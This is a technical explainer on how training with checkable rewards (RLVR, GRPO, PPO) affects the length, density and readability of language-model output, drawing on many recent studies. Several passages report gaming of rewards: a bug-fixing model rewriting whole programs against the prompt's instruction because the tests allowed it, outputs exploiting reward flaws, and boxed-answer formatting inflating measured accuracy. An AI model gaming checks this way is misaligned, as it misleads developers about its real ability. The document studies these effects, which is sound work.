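# How training on verifiable rewards changes the prose of language models

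## What a verifiable reward checks and what it leaves free

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, chiefly mathematics and coding. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the right ones more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use the method successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed. The mark depends only on whether the answer is right, so an attempt can be marked right even if a person can't follow the text around the answer. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, suspect that this is partly why recent AI prose is hard to read.

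Take a small problem: what do the prime numbers below 20 add up to? Here are two answers.

> The primes below 20 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Their sum is `\boxed{77}`.

> Primes <20: 2 3 5 7 11 13 17 19. Σ → `\boxed{77}`

Lambert uses this same sum to show how a checker works. By convention, models put their final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a command from mathematical typesetting. The checker uses a short search pattern to extract the contents of the box, then compares them with 77. Both answers score 1. A well-explained answer that gets the last addition wrong and gives 76 scores 0. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. For example, a function for the Fibonacci numbers must return 55 for the tenth, but its variable names and comments don't affect the score.

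A verifiable reward can still shape the few characters that the checker needs, though it leaves the rest of the response free. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, but a program that compares strings may reject one of them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of such errors, cites an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Training can therefore push a model toward the accepted notation. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models before and after RLVR on multiple-choice tests outside the training domain. Among outputs with a readable answer, the share containing a box rose from 26.6% to 58.3%. Much of the apparent gain in accuracy arose because extraction programs missed answers stated in ordinary text.

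### Where RLVR sits in training

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software uses those probabilities to pick the next one. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes how developers train a model to produce these probabilities. They first pre-train a base model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

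RLHF scores prose, though imperfectly. Lambert points out that a reward model has to weigh clarity and completeness as well as accuracy to rate an explanation of opportunity cost. RLVR replaces that model with a checking function, so clarity is no longer scored.

*Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term RLVR, put the training stages in the order that newcomers usually learn: supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then RLVR. Developers of reasoning models have since changed the order and use far more RLVR. Some also train a model to imitate the outputs of another that has already been through RLVR. The models in Lyu's comparison went straight from base model to RLVR, so they are unusually clean evidence of what RLVR does by itself. Most commercial models go through several stages, and an odd habit in the finished model could come from any of them.

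### How a right-or-wrong mark can push on style

Write the reward for the *i*-th answer as $r_i = 1$ if the check passes and $r_i = 0$ if it fails. The model still needs a rule that turns these marks into changes in probability. A common one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same problem and gives each an advantage:

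$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. In *DeepSeekMath* the rewards came from a trained reward model, whereas RLVR uses the 0-or-1 marks in the same formula. When the reward covers the answer as a whole, every token in the answer receives the same advantage, whether it is part of the decisive step in the algebra or of a phrase that is missing a "the". The original version also divides each answer's contribution by its length, which affects how long outputs grow.

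Suppose the model samples eight answers to one problem, four in a clipped style and four in plain sentences. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and training favors neither style. If instead three of the clipped answers and one of the plain ones are correct, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages then sum to 3 − 1 = +2 for the clipped style and 1 − 3 = −2 for the plain style, so training favors the clipped style even though the checker never scored style.

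| Correct answers | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Net for clipped | Net for plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clipped, 4 plain | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 clipped, 2 plain | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 clipped, 1 plain | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| 1 clipped, 0 plain | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.51 | −1.51 |

In the last row, one lucky correct answer to a hard problem gets a large advantage because successes are rare in its group, so training also reinforces the answer's style.

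These nets are bookkeeping, since the real update also depends on how each answer's probability responds to a change in the model's parameters. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact version for 0-or-1 rewards:

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in parameter space that would make the correct answers more likely, $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the wrong ones, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The bracket includes every average difference between right and wrong answers, including differences in style. When a group is unanimous, meaning all its answers are right or all are wrong, $\sigma$ is 0 and the group produces no update. Everything the model learns, including style, therefore comes from groups with both right and wrong answers. On Big-Math, a collection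 of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight.

Even if both styles were right exactly half the time, chance would give about 73% of groups like the one above more correct answers in one style than in the other. The resulting updates toward one style or the other should roughly cancel over many groups, but a training run is finite, and early imbalances change what the model samples next.

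Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy, usually the version that training started from. During training, the software compares the two models' token probabilities and deducts an amount that grows with the gap between them, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *DeepSeekMath* gave this deduction a weight of 0.04. Srivastava and Aggarwal say it is meant to keep the model from producing gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward. It also limits changes in style, whether they make the prose clearer or murkier. The penalty is optional, and although Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) list it as part of a typical setup in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out.

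### Three routes from training to style

One way training can change style, shown in the eight-answer example, is through the style's correlation with correctness. The style may help cause the right answer, as when writing out each intermediate step prevents a slip. Or it may only accompany the right answer, as when the model happens to write tersely whenever it uses a method that works. The advantage formula reinforces the style in both cases. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) has a fairly direct example. On logic puzzles, training with correct rewards reduced how often Qwen2.5-7B wrote program code in its reasoning, while random rewards and rewards for formatting alone had no significant effect. Correlation is the natural explanation, since the habit changed only when the reward carried information about correctness.

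Researchers can also measure within-group correlation. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a model to argue about moral dilemmas and recorded how features of its style tracked the advantage within groups of eight. Of the features that changed consistently across their training runs, half had a significant link to the reward, and 82% of those moved in the direction it favoured. The reward came from a model judging the arguments, so the figures don't show how strong such links are when a program does the checking. The same analysis would work there, and it would be good to see someone do it for mathematics. A few features, including bulleted lists, spread even though the reward slightly disfavoured them, so correlation with reward doesn't explain every change.

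The training algorithm can also have side effects that change style even where the reward doesn't depend on it. Clark and colleagues trained a small model to turn structured records of events into English sentences, where both a longer and a shorter wording were valid. Without a length penalty or a KL penalty, the model's final preference for the shorter wording ranged from 0% to 100% across random seeds. My best guess is that the chance imbalances described above caused this, with nothing to pull the model back, but there were only three seeds per setting.

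A more systematic side effect may come from clipping, a cap on how much one update can reward a change in a token's probability. The cap is a ratio, so at 1.2 a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before the cap applies, while a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the argument that this favours responses the model was already likely to give. If that holds for style, the model's usual style would become more common. The same paper reports a dispute over whether the effect explains much, but that dispute concerns accuracy under random rewards, and nobody in it has tested whether the effect extends to prose.

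The last and simplest route is for developers to add something to the check. Tu and colleagues note that rewards often have several components, such as correctness, adequate citation and appropriate refusal. A length penalty is also common, and developers can use a language model as a judge. Small additions can matter a lot under GRPO. If a length penalty takes 0.01 from each clipped answer and 0.02 from each plain one in the earlier group of eight correct answers, the rewards become 0.99 and 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this difference of 0.01 produces advantages of +1 and −1. The clipped answers' advantages add up to +4, twice their total in the example where clipped answers were correct more often.

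Adding a term to the reward can also push a model towards human habits. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix bugs with unit tests as the only reward. It learned to rewrite programs from scratch, which the tests did not penalize, although the prompt told it not to. They then multiplied the test result by a second score, from a model trained to tell human fixes from machine ones, so that a fix had to pass the tests and look human to get a high reward. Accuracy held up and the edits shrank to roughly human size, so the model had not needed to rewrite whole programs to get the answer right.

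### Which text, and which kind of "hard to read"

Models trained this way commonly write two texts: a reasoning trace while working on the problem, and a final answer addressed to the user. A finding about one is weak evidence about the other. Lambert compares two DeepSeek models' responses to a request for a short poem about a goldfish. V3 writes the poem immediately, while R1 first writes a paragraph of notes about bowls, words for swimming and the need to avoid clichés. A checker usually needs only the final result, but ordinary GRPO applies the advantage to the trace as well, so a style can spread there even if the trace is never scored. Some researchers block this, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did in their main run by letting the reward update only the visible answer.

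Complaints about either text also tend to mix up three properties. One is verbosity, which means using more words than the content needs. "It is worth noting that, when we carry out the addition of 12 and 5, the result that we arrive at is 17" uses twenty-three words to say that 12 + 5 = 17.

Information density is how much content each word carries. "Retry-cap rollback cleared Tuesday's backlog" is dense. The plain version, "The backlog that built up on Tuesday went away after we undid the change to the limit on retries", takes nineteen words to convey much the same thing in place of five. Density is not the same as brevity, because a text can be long and dense at once:

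> Rolling back the retry cap cleared Tuesday's backlog by 14:10. Both EU replicas kept rejecting stale tokens, so we now flush the cache before renewing tokens. Replica 1 has recovered, but replica 2 still drops 3% of renewals. All of these come from pre-March clients, which use a fallback header that the new parser ignores. The interim fix is a header shim for the EU only, and the permanent fix has to wait for parser release 4.2.

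Someone counting words would find several pages written that way verbose, though there is hardly a word to cut. This is why *Creative Priming* (2026) measures response length and sentence length separately. Its proposed method produced longer sentences than any of its rivals, in responses shorter than the reference.

Legibility is how easily a given reader, who may be a model, can follow a text. "Use B here, for the same reason as in case 2" is short and uses everyday words, but only someone who has just read about B and case 2 will follow it without effort. Clark and colleagues point out that current models can attend to the whole of a very long context, while human memory loses detail with distance. A label defined forty paragraphs earlier is therefore much harder for a person to follow than for a model.

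Density and legibility conflict to some degree. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) examined 496 pairs of human texts and model rewrites and found that the more a rewrite shortened its original, the more the predicted reading time per word tended to rise. Because this measure is per word, a reader may still finish a much shorter text sooner.

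## Why training on checkable answers can make outputs longer

R1-Zero, a precursor of DeepSeek's R1, gave longer and longer responses as it trained, although the reward did not depend on length (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). DeepSeek started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded the model only for getting the final answer right and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and average response length increased too.

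Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared the model before and after training on the same 500 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. These are the average lengths in characters:

| Response | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

The averages cover the whole response, but nearly all of the growth must be in the reasoning trace, because R1-Zero's summary after the trace gave only the final answer, according to Guo and colleagues. So this case is not evidence that RLVR lengthens the text addressed to the user.

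Guo and colleagues think the model learned to think for longer because doing so helped, and they attribute the growth in length to "intrinsic adaptation". As evidence, they count words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", which rose five- to sevenfold. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an eightfold growth in length would by itself multiply the count of any common word by about eight. The timing of "wait" is stronger evidence, since the word was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

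At about the same time, at step 8,200, the team also raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. A response that hits the limit before giving an answer scores 0, so the old limit had in effect penalised the longest attempts. The jump in accuracy suggests that some of them needed the extra tokens. Responses don't simply grow until they reach the limit, though. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, lists one project with a limit of 24,000 tokens whose responses settled at about 9,000, and another with a limit of 16,000 whose responses settled at about 5,000.

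### Working and padding

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate results lets it do more before it gives an answer. To multiply 37 by 48, it might write "37 × 50 is 1,850 and 37 × 2 is 74, so the answer is 1,776". When writing out steps like these makes right answers more likely, training reinforces it, and outputs can get longer as a result.

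In "I need to multiply 37 by 48. So the task is to find the product of 37 and 48," the second sentence repeats the first and brings the answer no closer. Checking is only sometimes useful. Redoing the multiplication by another method may catch a mistake, but writing "let me double-check" and copying out the same line almost never will.

Length alone doesn't show whether extra text is useful working or padding, so researchers have to test whether the text changes accuracy. Liu and colleagues did this for self-reflection in R1-Zero. They took questions on which the model had reflected in at least one of eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. They add that reflection may still have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches.

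Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers across a whole test is less informative, because hard problems need more working and also produce more mistakes. Wrong answers would therefore be longer on average even if every extra token helped. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) take such gaps as a sign that concise reasoning goes with accuracy. They report that a small model trained to imitate R1 used an average of 3,518 tokens when it was right on MATH-500 and 11,519 when it was wrong.

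Rewarding length directly gives a cleaner test. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an attempt to get R1-like reasoning from a small vision-language model by rewarding longer responses. Average length grew substantially, but accuracy stayed about the same.

### The division by length in GRPO

Some of the padding may come from a detail of the training formula. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the original GRPO objective is

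$$J = \frac{J_1 + J_2 + \dots + J_G}{G}, \qquad J_i = \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\left(\rho_{i,1} + \rho_{i,2} + \dots + \rho_{i,|o_i|}\right)$$

Here $J_i$ is the contribution of answer $i$, $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in that answer, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of its token $t$ divided by the token's probability when the model sampled the answer. Every $\rho_{i,t}$ equals 1 at the start of an update, so each token in answer $i$ gets a push of $A_i/|o_i|$, apart from the constant $1/G$. For advantages of −1 and +1, that gives:

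| Answer | Push per token, 1,000 tokens | Push per token, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (advantage −1) | −0.001 | −0.00025 |
| Right (advantage +1) | +0.001 | +0.00025 |

Suppose the model is stuck on a problem, and its next token will lead either to a quick wrong guess or to a long, fruitless case analysis. Both score 0, but training pushes down the token that leads to the quick guess four times as hard as the other, so the long failure becomes more likely relative to the short one. Among right answers, training pushes the short ones up harder, so they become more likely relative to the long ones.

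Liu and colleagues show that this division has no place in a method for maximising the average reward. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a plain sum over tokens. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\bar{r})\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla\log\pi(o_{i,t})\right]$$

where $\pi(o_{i,t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ given everything before it. Neither the answer's length nor the standard deviation $\sigma$ appears. Their correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drops both divisions. In code, a constant such as the maximum response length takes the place of the answer's own length. With a constant of 4,000 and the advantage still at −1, every token gets −0.00025 in both wrong answers.

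One test of the correction, Dr. GRPO, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with a plain correctness reward. Responses grew under both Dr. GRPO and ordinary GRPO while the reward was rising. Under ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, which Dr. GRPO largely prevented. Dr. GRPO also made wrong responses much shorter on five mathematics benchmarks, without a loss of accuracy. A Llama model with extra mathematical pre-training gave a similar result. All of these lengths are for the whole response.

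Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, so the experiment doesn't strictly isolate the effect of dividing by length. Dividing by length is still the likelier cause, since dividing by $\sigma$ changes how much each problem counts but treats long and short answers to the same problem alike. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) has evidence that the wrong answers matter. It used a simpler training method that also spread each answer's score over its tokens, and learning from right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than learning from right answers alone. The correction also doesn't seem to hurt accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected formula to repeat a comparison of training on right and wrong answers, and found the same performance trends. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists Dr. GRPO among its repairs to GRPO.

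Liu and colleagues suggest that the bias contributed to R1-Zero's growth in output length, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The formula favours longer wrong answers and shorter right ones, whereas R1-Zero's right and wrong answers both grew about eightfold. This comparison isn't decisive, because habits learned from wrong answers could have spread to right ones, and the mix of problems in each row of the table changed as the model improved. There is also some doubt about whether the bias was present in that run, because the objective in *DeepSeekMath* divides by length but the one Guo and colleagues print for R1-Zero does not.

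### PPO and problems the model cannot solve

Fatemi and colleagues make a related argument about proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. PPO doesn't compare answers within a group. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict the eventual reward from each point in the text. A token's advantage depends on how the prediction changes after it:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

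Each $\delta$ is the change in the prediction at one token, and $\lambda$, often 0.95, makes later changes count for less. At the last token, $\delta$ is the gap $R$ between the actual reward and the final prediction. If the prediction barely moves before then, the last token gets an advantage of about $R$, the one before it $0.95R$, and so on backwards. However long the answer is, these add up to at most $R/(1-0.95) = 20R$. Averaging over the $T$ tokens of the answer gives a loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, of about

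$$L \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

For a wrong answer with $R = -0.5$, the loss falls from 0.01 at 1,000 tokens to 0.0025 at 4,000. For a right answer with $R = +1$, it rises from −0.02 to −0.005 over the same range. Longer wrong answers and shorter right answers therefore have lower losses. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that wrong answers push the model towards longer outputs and right answers push it towards shorter ones. The push towards longer outputs persists if the training set contains problems that the model never solves.

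The argument assumes that the value model's predictions change very little from token to token. In the 4,000-token example, changes of more than 0.000125 per token could in the worst case outweigh the whole effect, though rises and falls would probably largely cancel out. The argument also assumes that $R$ stays negative for wrong answers. If the value model had learned to predict failure on an unsolvable problem, $R$ would be close to 0 and the push toward longer outputs would fade.

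Another assumption is that the code averages the loss over each answer's own length. Without that step, $T$ drops out of the formula. Liu and colleagues found this averaging in all five open-source PPO implementations they inspected, and point out that PPO's objective doesn't include it. Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer has more terms in its sum as well as a larger divisor. That is true of the answer's total, but the push on a single token is what matters where a short and a long answer diverge. Their own theorem about correct answers compares the first tokens of a short and a long answer and depends on the same division by length, so the two groups agree more than their dispute suggests.

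Fatemi and colleagues tested the argument by using PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it had failed to solve in many attempts. Every answer got a reward of −0.5. As responses grew, the loss fell. They call this direct evidence that minimising the loss drives length, but the formula implies that the loss on wrong answers will fall whenever they get longer, whatever the cause. The growth itself is the more interesting result, but four problems without a comparison run aren't enough to establish its cause. According to Guo and colleagues, PPO may also hold length down, because it usually deducts its KL penalty at every token and the deductions add up over a long answer.

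Under GRPO, by contrast, when the model always fails a problem, every response in the group gets the same reward, so only the KL penalty is left in the loss. When Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on four olympiad problems of this kind, the responses fell to fewer than 80 tokens.

As a remedy, they tested a second phase of PPO on two models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They used eight MATH problems that the models could solve at least occasionally, and measured the length of the whole response.

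| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| 1.5B, science questions (MMLU-STEM) | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 92.9% | 90.3% | 3,718 | 2,041 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 51.7% | 10,510 | 6,632 |
| 7B, science questions (MMLU-STEM) | 50.7% | 58.1% | 1,093 | 701 |

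As Fatemi and colleagues say, accuracy held up on average, but this was because of the science questions. On every mathematics test, accuracy fell by between one and a little over three points. The researchers also chose checkpoints that gave short responses while staying reasonably accurate. Even so, MATH-500 responses became 59% shorter while accuracy fell by only about three points, which suggests that much of the original length was padding.

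### Keeping easy problems in training

Developers often remove easy problems before RLVR, because a group in which every answer is right produces no update. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, suspected that this makes outputs longer, since the remaining problems need longer solutions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with GRPO on a set that contained extra moderately easy problems, and then continued on harder ones. They rewarded correctness and did not penalize length. The table gives AIME 2025 scores and whole-output lengths with a limit of 42,000 tokens. The 30B model is included for comparison and did not receive this training.

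| Model | AIME 2025 | Tokens on AIME 2025 | Average tokens, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before | 73.3% | 21,090 | 11,491 |
| After the easy-problem stage | 60.0% | 10,604 | 6,270 |
| After the harder stage | 70.0% | 9,368 | 5,712 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, untrained comparison | 86.7% | 17,888 | 9,946 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the drop from the starting score to the final one amounts to a single problem. The score fell by four problems after the easy-problem stage, then rose by three after the harder stage. Outputs got shorter on some benchmarks, but on GSM-Plus, a set of school arithmetic problems, they grew from 1,792 tokens to 1,893.

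It isn't clear that the easy problems caused the saving. Training had a limit of 16,384 tokens, which penalized long attempts, and more than 15% of responses reached it at the start. This pressure was strong, since the starting model scored only about 33% on AIME 2025 under the limit, compared with 73.3% when it had 42,000 tokens. Bounhar and colleagues say the limit was part of the mechanism, but they didn't test the same limit without the extra easy problems.

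Bounhar and colleagues' explanation of the original lengthening also has a gap. Hard problems may need long solutions, but that isn't enough to give long attempts an advantage, because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem and the long ones must score higher than the shorter ones. Their second argument comes from information theory. On average, reading more of a response can't make its final answer harder to predict, so a model can reduce its uncertainty by writing more. But the reduction may be zero, as with pure filler, and a model can also become more certain of a wrong answer.

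### When RLVR shortens outputs

Training on checkable answers can also remove padding without a length penalty. In an informal write-up, Wu (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-3B on 12,000 mathematics problems and counting the tokens that the model wrote after its boxed answer. That text comes too late to help solve the problem, so counting it measures padding unusually directly. Accuracy stopped improving before step 30 of 93, but the trailing text kept shrinking. Most of that text came from a few extremely long responses, which became rarer.

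The reward did not directly favour this change. Wu noticed that responses containing program code tended to be more verbose, and that code became less common during training. *Mirage or Method?* found a similar decline in code on logic puzzles. If responses with code were also wrong more often, training would have made them rarer, which would also have reduced the trailing text.

Whether outputs get longer also depends on the starting model and the task. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* also covers training a model that had already learned to follow instructions, without the reward for length. That model's responses shortened sharply in the first steps and then stayed short, while accuracy improved. *Rank-R1* (2025) found that the responses of models trained to rank search results didn't grow noticeably longer as the reward rose. It suggests this is because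 the models could already reason passably before training and ranking needs less reasoning than mathematics does.

### RLHF's preference for long answers

RLHF can make outputs longer for a different reason, which researchers knew about before RLVR became common. Its reward model scores the text itself and can give higher scores for length rather than quality. Singhal and colleagues (2024), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that reward models favoured longer answers. An extra paragraph can then raise the score without making the answer more correct. A correctness check gives no credit for such a paragraph, so RLVR can encourage padding only indirectly. The two kinds of training also tend to lengthen different texts. RLHF acts most directly on the answer that people read, while the growth in R1-Zero was in the trace.

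DeepSeek took precautions against this preference when it trained R1, which went through both kinds of training. Guo and colleagues trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, and kept the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length overall. They instructed the model that judged the pairs to consider whether an answer was concise. The reward model scored only the final answer, not the trace.

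R1's final answers are also much fuller than R1-Zero's, but the correctness reward isn't the obvious cause. R1-Zero gave only a result after its trace, so Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 turn traces into clear, concise solutions that showed the key steps, then trained R1 to imitate them.

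## Information density and the pressure to use fewer words

Even a long output can be hard to follow if it leaves out words that a reader needs. Clark and colleagues think recent models write this way. They argue that human language evolved for communication, so it balances ease of producing a sentence against ease of understanding it. Training on mathematics and code instead rewards correct results, and limits on how much text a model can hold in its context make short wordings useful. They tested this argument by looking for hard-to-read constructions in text from 14 models, and by training a small model with a length penalty, a deduction for every token, to see whether its grammar would change.

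### Why people include optional words

"I think that she left" and "I think she left" mean the same thing, and English speakers use both. The theory of uniform information density predicts when they will add the extra word. *Uniform Information Density and Syntactic Reduction* (2025) defines the information in a word or other unit $u$ as

$$I(u) = -\log P(u \mid \text{context})$$

The less predictable a word is, the more information it carries. According to the theory, people spread information as evenly as they can so that listeners never have to take in too much at once.

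In "The landlord confirmed (that) we can stay", the word "that" is optional. A noun phrase such as "the booking" often follows "confirmed", so a new clause is mildly surprising. If a clause follows one time in eight, its arrival conveys 3 bits of information (using base-2 logarithms). If one such clause in sixteen begins with "we", the choice of "we" adds 4 bits. Without "that", the word "we" conveys all 7 bits. With "that", readers learn one word earlier that a clause is starting, and "we" conveys only 4. A clause is less surprising after "think". If one follows half the time, its arrival conveys only 1 bit.

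| | "we" without "that" | "that" | "we" after "that" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "confirmed" | 7 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
| After "think" | 5 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits |

These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be messier. In this example, "that" lowers the peak by 3 bits after "confirmed" but by only 1 bit after "think", so it is more useful after "confirmed". In 2010, the psycholinguist Florian Jaeger found the same tendency in real English, where people are more likely to include "that" when the coming clause is less predictable.

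In *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), Li and Xu turn this into a score for each "that". The score is the jump in information between the words on either side when "that" is omitted, minus the sum of the two jumps when it is included. If the verb in the example carries 3 bits, the score is 4 − 1 = 3 after "confirmed" and 2 − 5 = −3 after "think". A positive score means "that" is necessary. Li and Xu trained a Llama model to prefer evenly spread information, and it was better at including necessary "that"s and omitting redundant ones than versions trained in two other ways. The training and the test are based on the same theory, so this result isn't independent evidence that people found the text easier to read.

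A length penalty makes no such distinction. It charges one token for "that" after "confirmed" and one token for "that" after "think".

### Six features linked to difficult reading

Psychologists have traced reading difficulty to two main sources, which MIT News describes as difficulty in expectation and difficulty in memory retrieval. A reader may be unable to predict the next word, or may lose track of an earlier one. "The fact that the doctor who the lawyer distrusted annoyed the patient was surprising" is hard mostly because the reader has to remember "the fact" until reaching "was surprising".

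Clark and colleagues chose six features that earlier research had linked to difficulty and that might also save words.

| Feature | Compact wording | Plainer wording | Why it may be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word pair | refund fatigue | people are tired of asking for refunds | The second word is hard to predict |
| Long dependency | The bill for the repairs we did in May arrived | We did the repairs in May, and the bill has arrived | "Bill" is far from its verb |
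| Object relative clause without "that" | the cake Sam baked | the cake that Sam baked | Nothing marks where the clause starts |
| Stacked nouns | hospital car park ticket machine | the ticket machine in the hospital's car park | The reader has to work out which nouns go together |
| Verb made from a noun | spreadsheet the costs | put the costs in a spreadsheet | The word looks like a noun at first |
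| Inanimate subject with an animate verb | the form forgot my address | my address is missing from the form | Readers expect a person to do the forgetting |

The researchers measured rare wording by counting pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a reference collection of human text. They also used a model of three-word sequences, fitted to the same collection, to measure how surprising each word was. Dependencies tend to be longer in longer sentences, so they dropped sentences of more than 30 words and adjusted the rest to a standard mix of sentence lengths. A noun stack had to contain at least three nouns.

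One sentence can contain all six features:

> The school trip deposit deadline the office set, despite two reminder emails, ambushed parents, so we bucketed late payers.

That takes 19 words. A plain version takes 43:

> The office set a deadline for the school trip deposit and emailed parents two reminders, but many still did not know about the deadline, so we have put the parents who paid late into a separate group.

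The first version has a stack of four nouns, then a clause without "that", then a phrase that separates "deadline" from its verb. "Ambushed" treats the deadline as an attacker, and "bucketed" turns a noun into a verb. Most of the extra words in the plain version are small words like "for", "but" and "who", which show how the parts of the sentence relate. In the dense version, "ambushed" could mean that the parents didn't know about the deadline or that they had forgotten it, so the plain version had to specify which.

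### Text from 14 models

Clark and colleagues tested nine models at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, and the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. They also tested five small open models from the Llama and Olmo families. Two of these were base models, which can't hold a chat, so they only wrote essays.

| Setting | Model text | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 120 conversations from 12 models | Film and television subtitles |
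| Coding | 45 sessions from 9 models | Posts on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites |
| Essays | 980 essays from 14 models | 2,934 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12 |

The chats covered ten everyday topics, such as learning the guitar at 40 or getting a first dog. In the coding sessions, each model searched five public repositories for bugs, fixed them and answered questions about the fixes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user in both settings. The researchers removed code blocks and analysed only the last text a model wrote in reply to each message, so their results cover prose addressed to users but not reasoning traces.

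A model might use more noun stacks than people because it discusses more technical subjects. To control for content, Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back into English. If a feature became rarer after this, they inferred that it came from the model's wording rather than the content.

| Feature | Original compared with its round trip | Models compared with human text |
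|---|---|---|
| Rare wording | More common in all three settings, for almost all frontier models | More common than in student essays, for all nine frontier and near-frontier models |
| Verbs made from nouns | Largely the same pattern | No consistent excess reported |
| Inanimate subjects with animate verbs | Largely the same pattern | More common than in student essays, for all nine |
| Object relatives without "that" | More common; those with "that" or "which" were less common | More common in conversation, for most of the nine |
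| Stacked nouns | More common in chat and coding; a significant change for only two models in essays | More common in conversation, for most of the nine |
| Long dependencies | Longer in chat and coding; the same or slightly shorter in essays | Longer in conversation, for most of the nine |

Several differences were smaller in the essays. Clark and colleagues suggest this is because models compress more during a long exchange, whereas an essay answers a single prompt. That is plausible, since a model can reuse labels from earlier in a conversation. But the difference in genre could also explain it, because models have many student essays from the internet to imitate. Comparing the first reply in each chat with the twelfth would separate the two explanations, and the researchers already have the text to do this.

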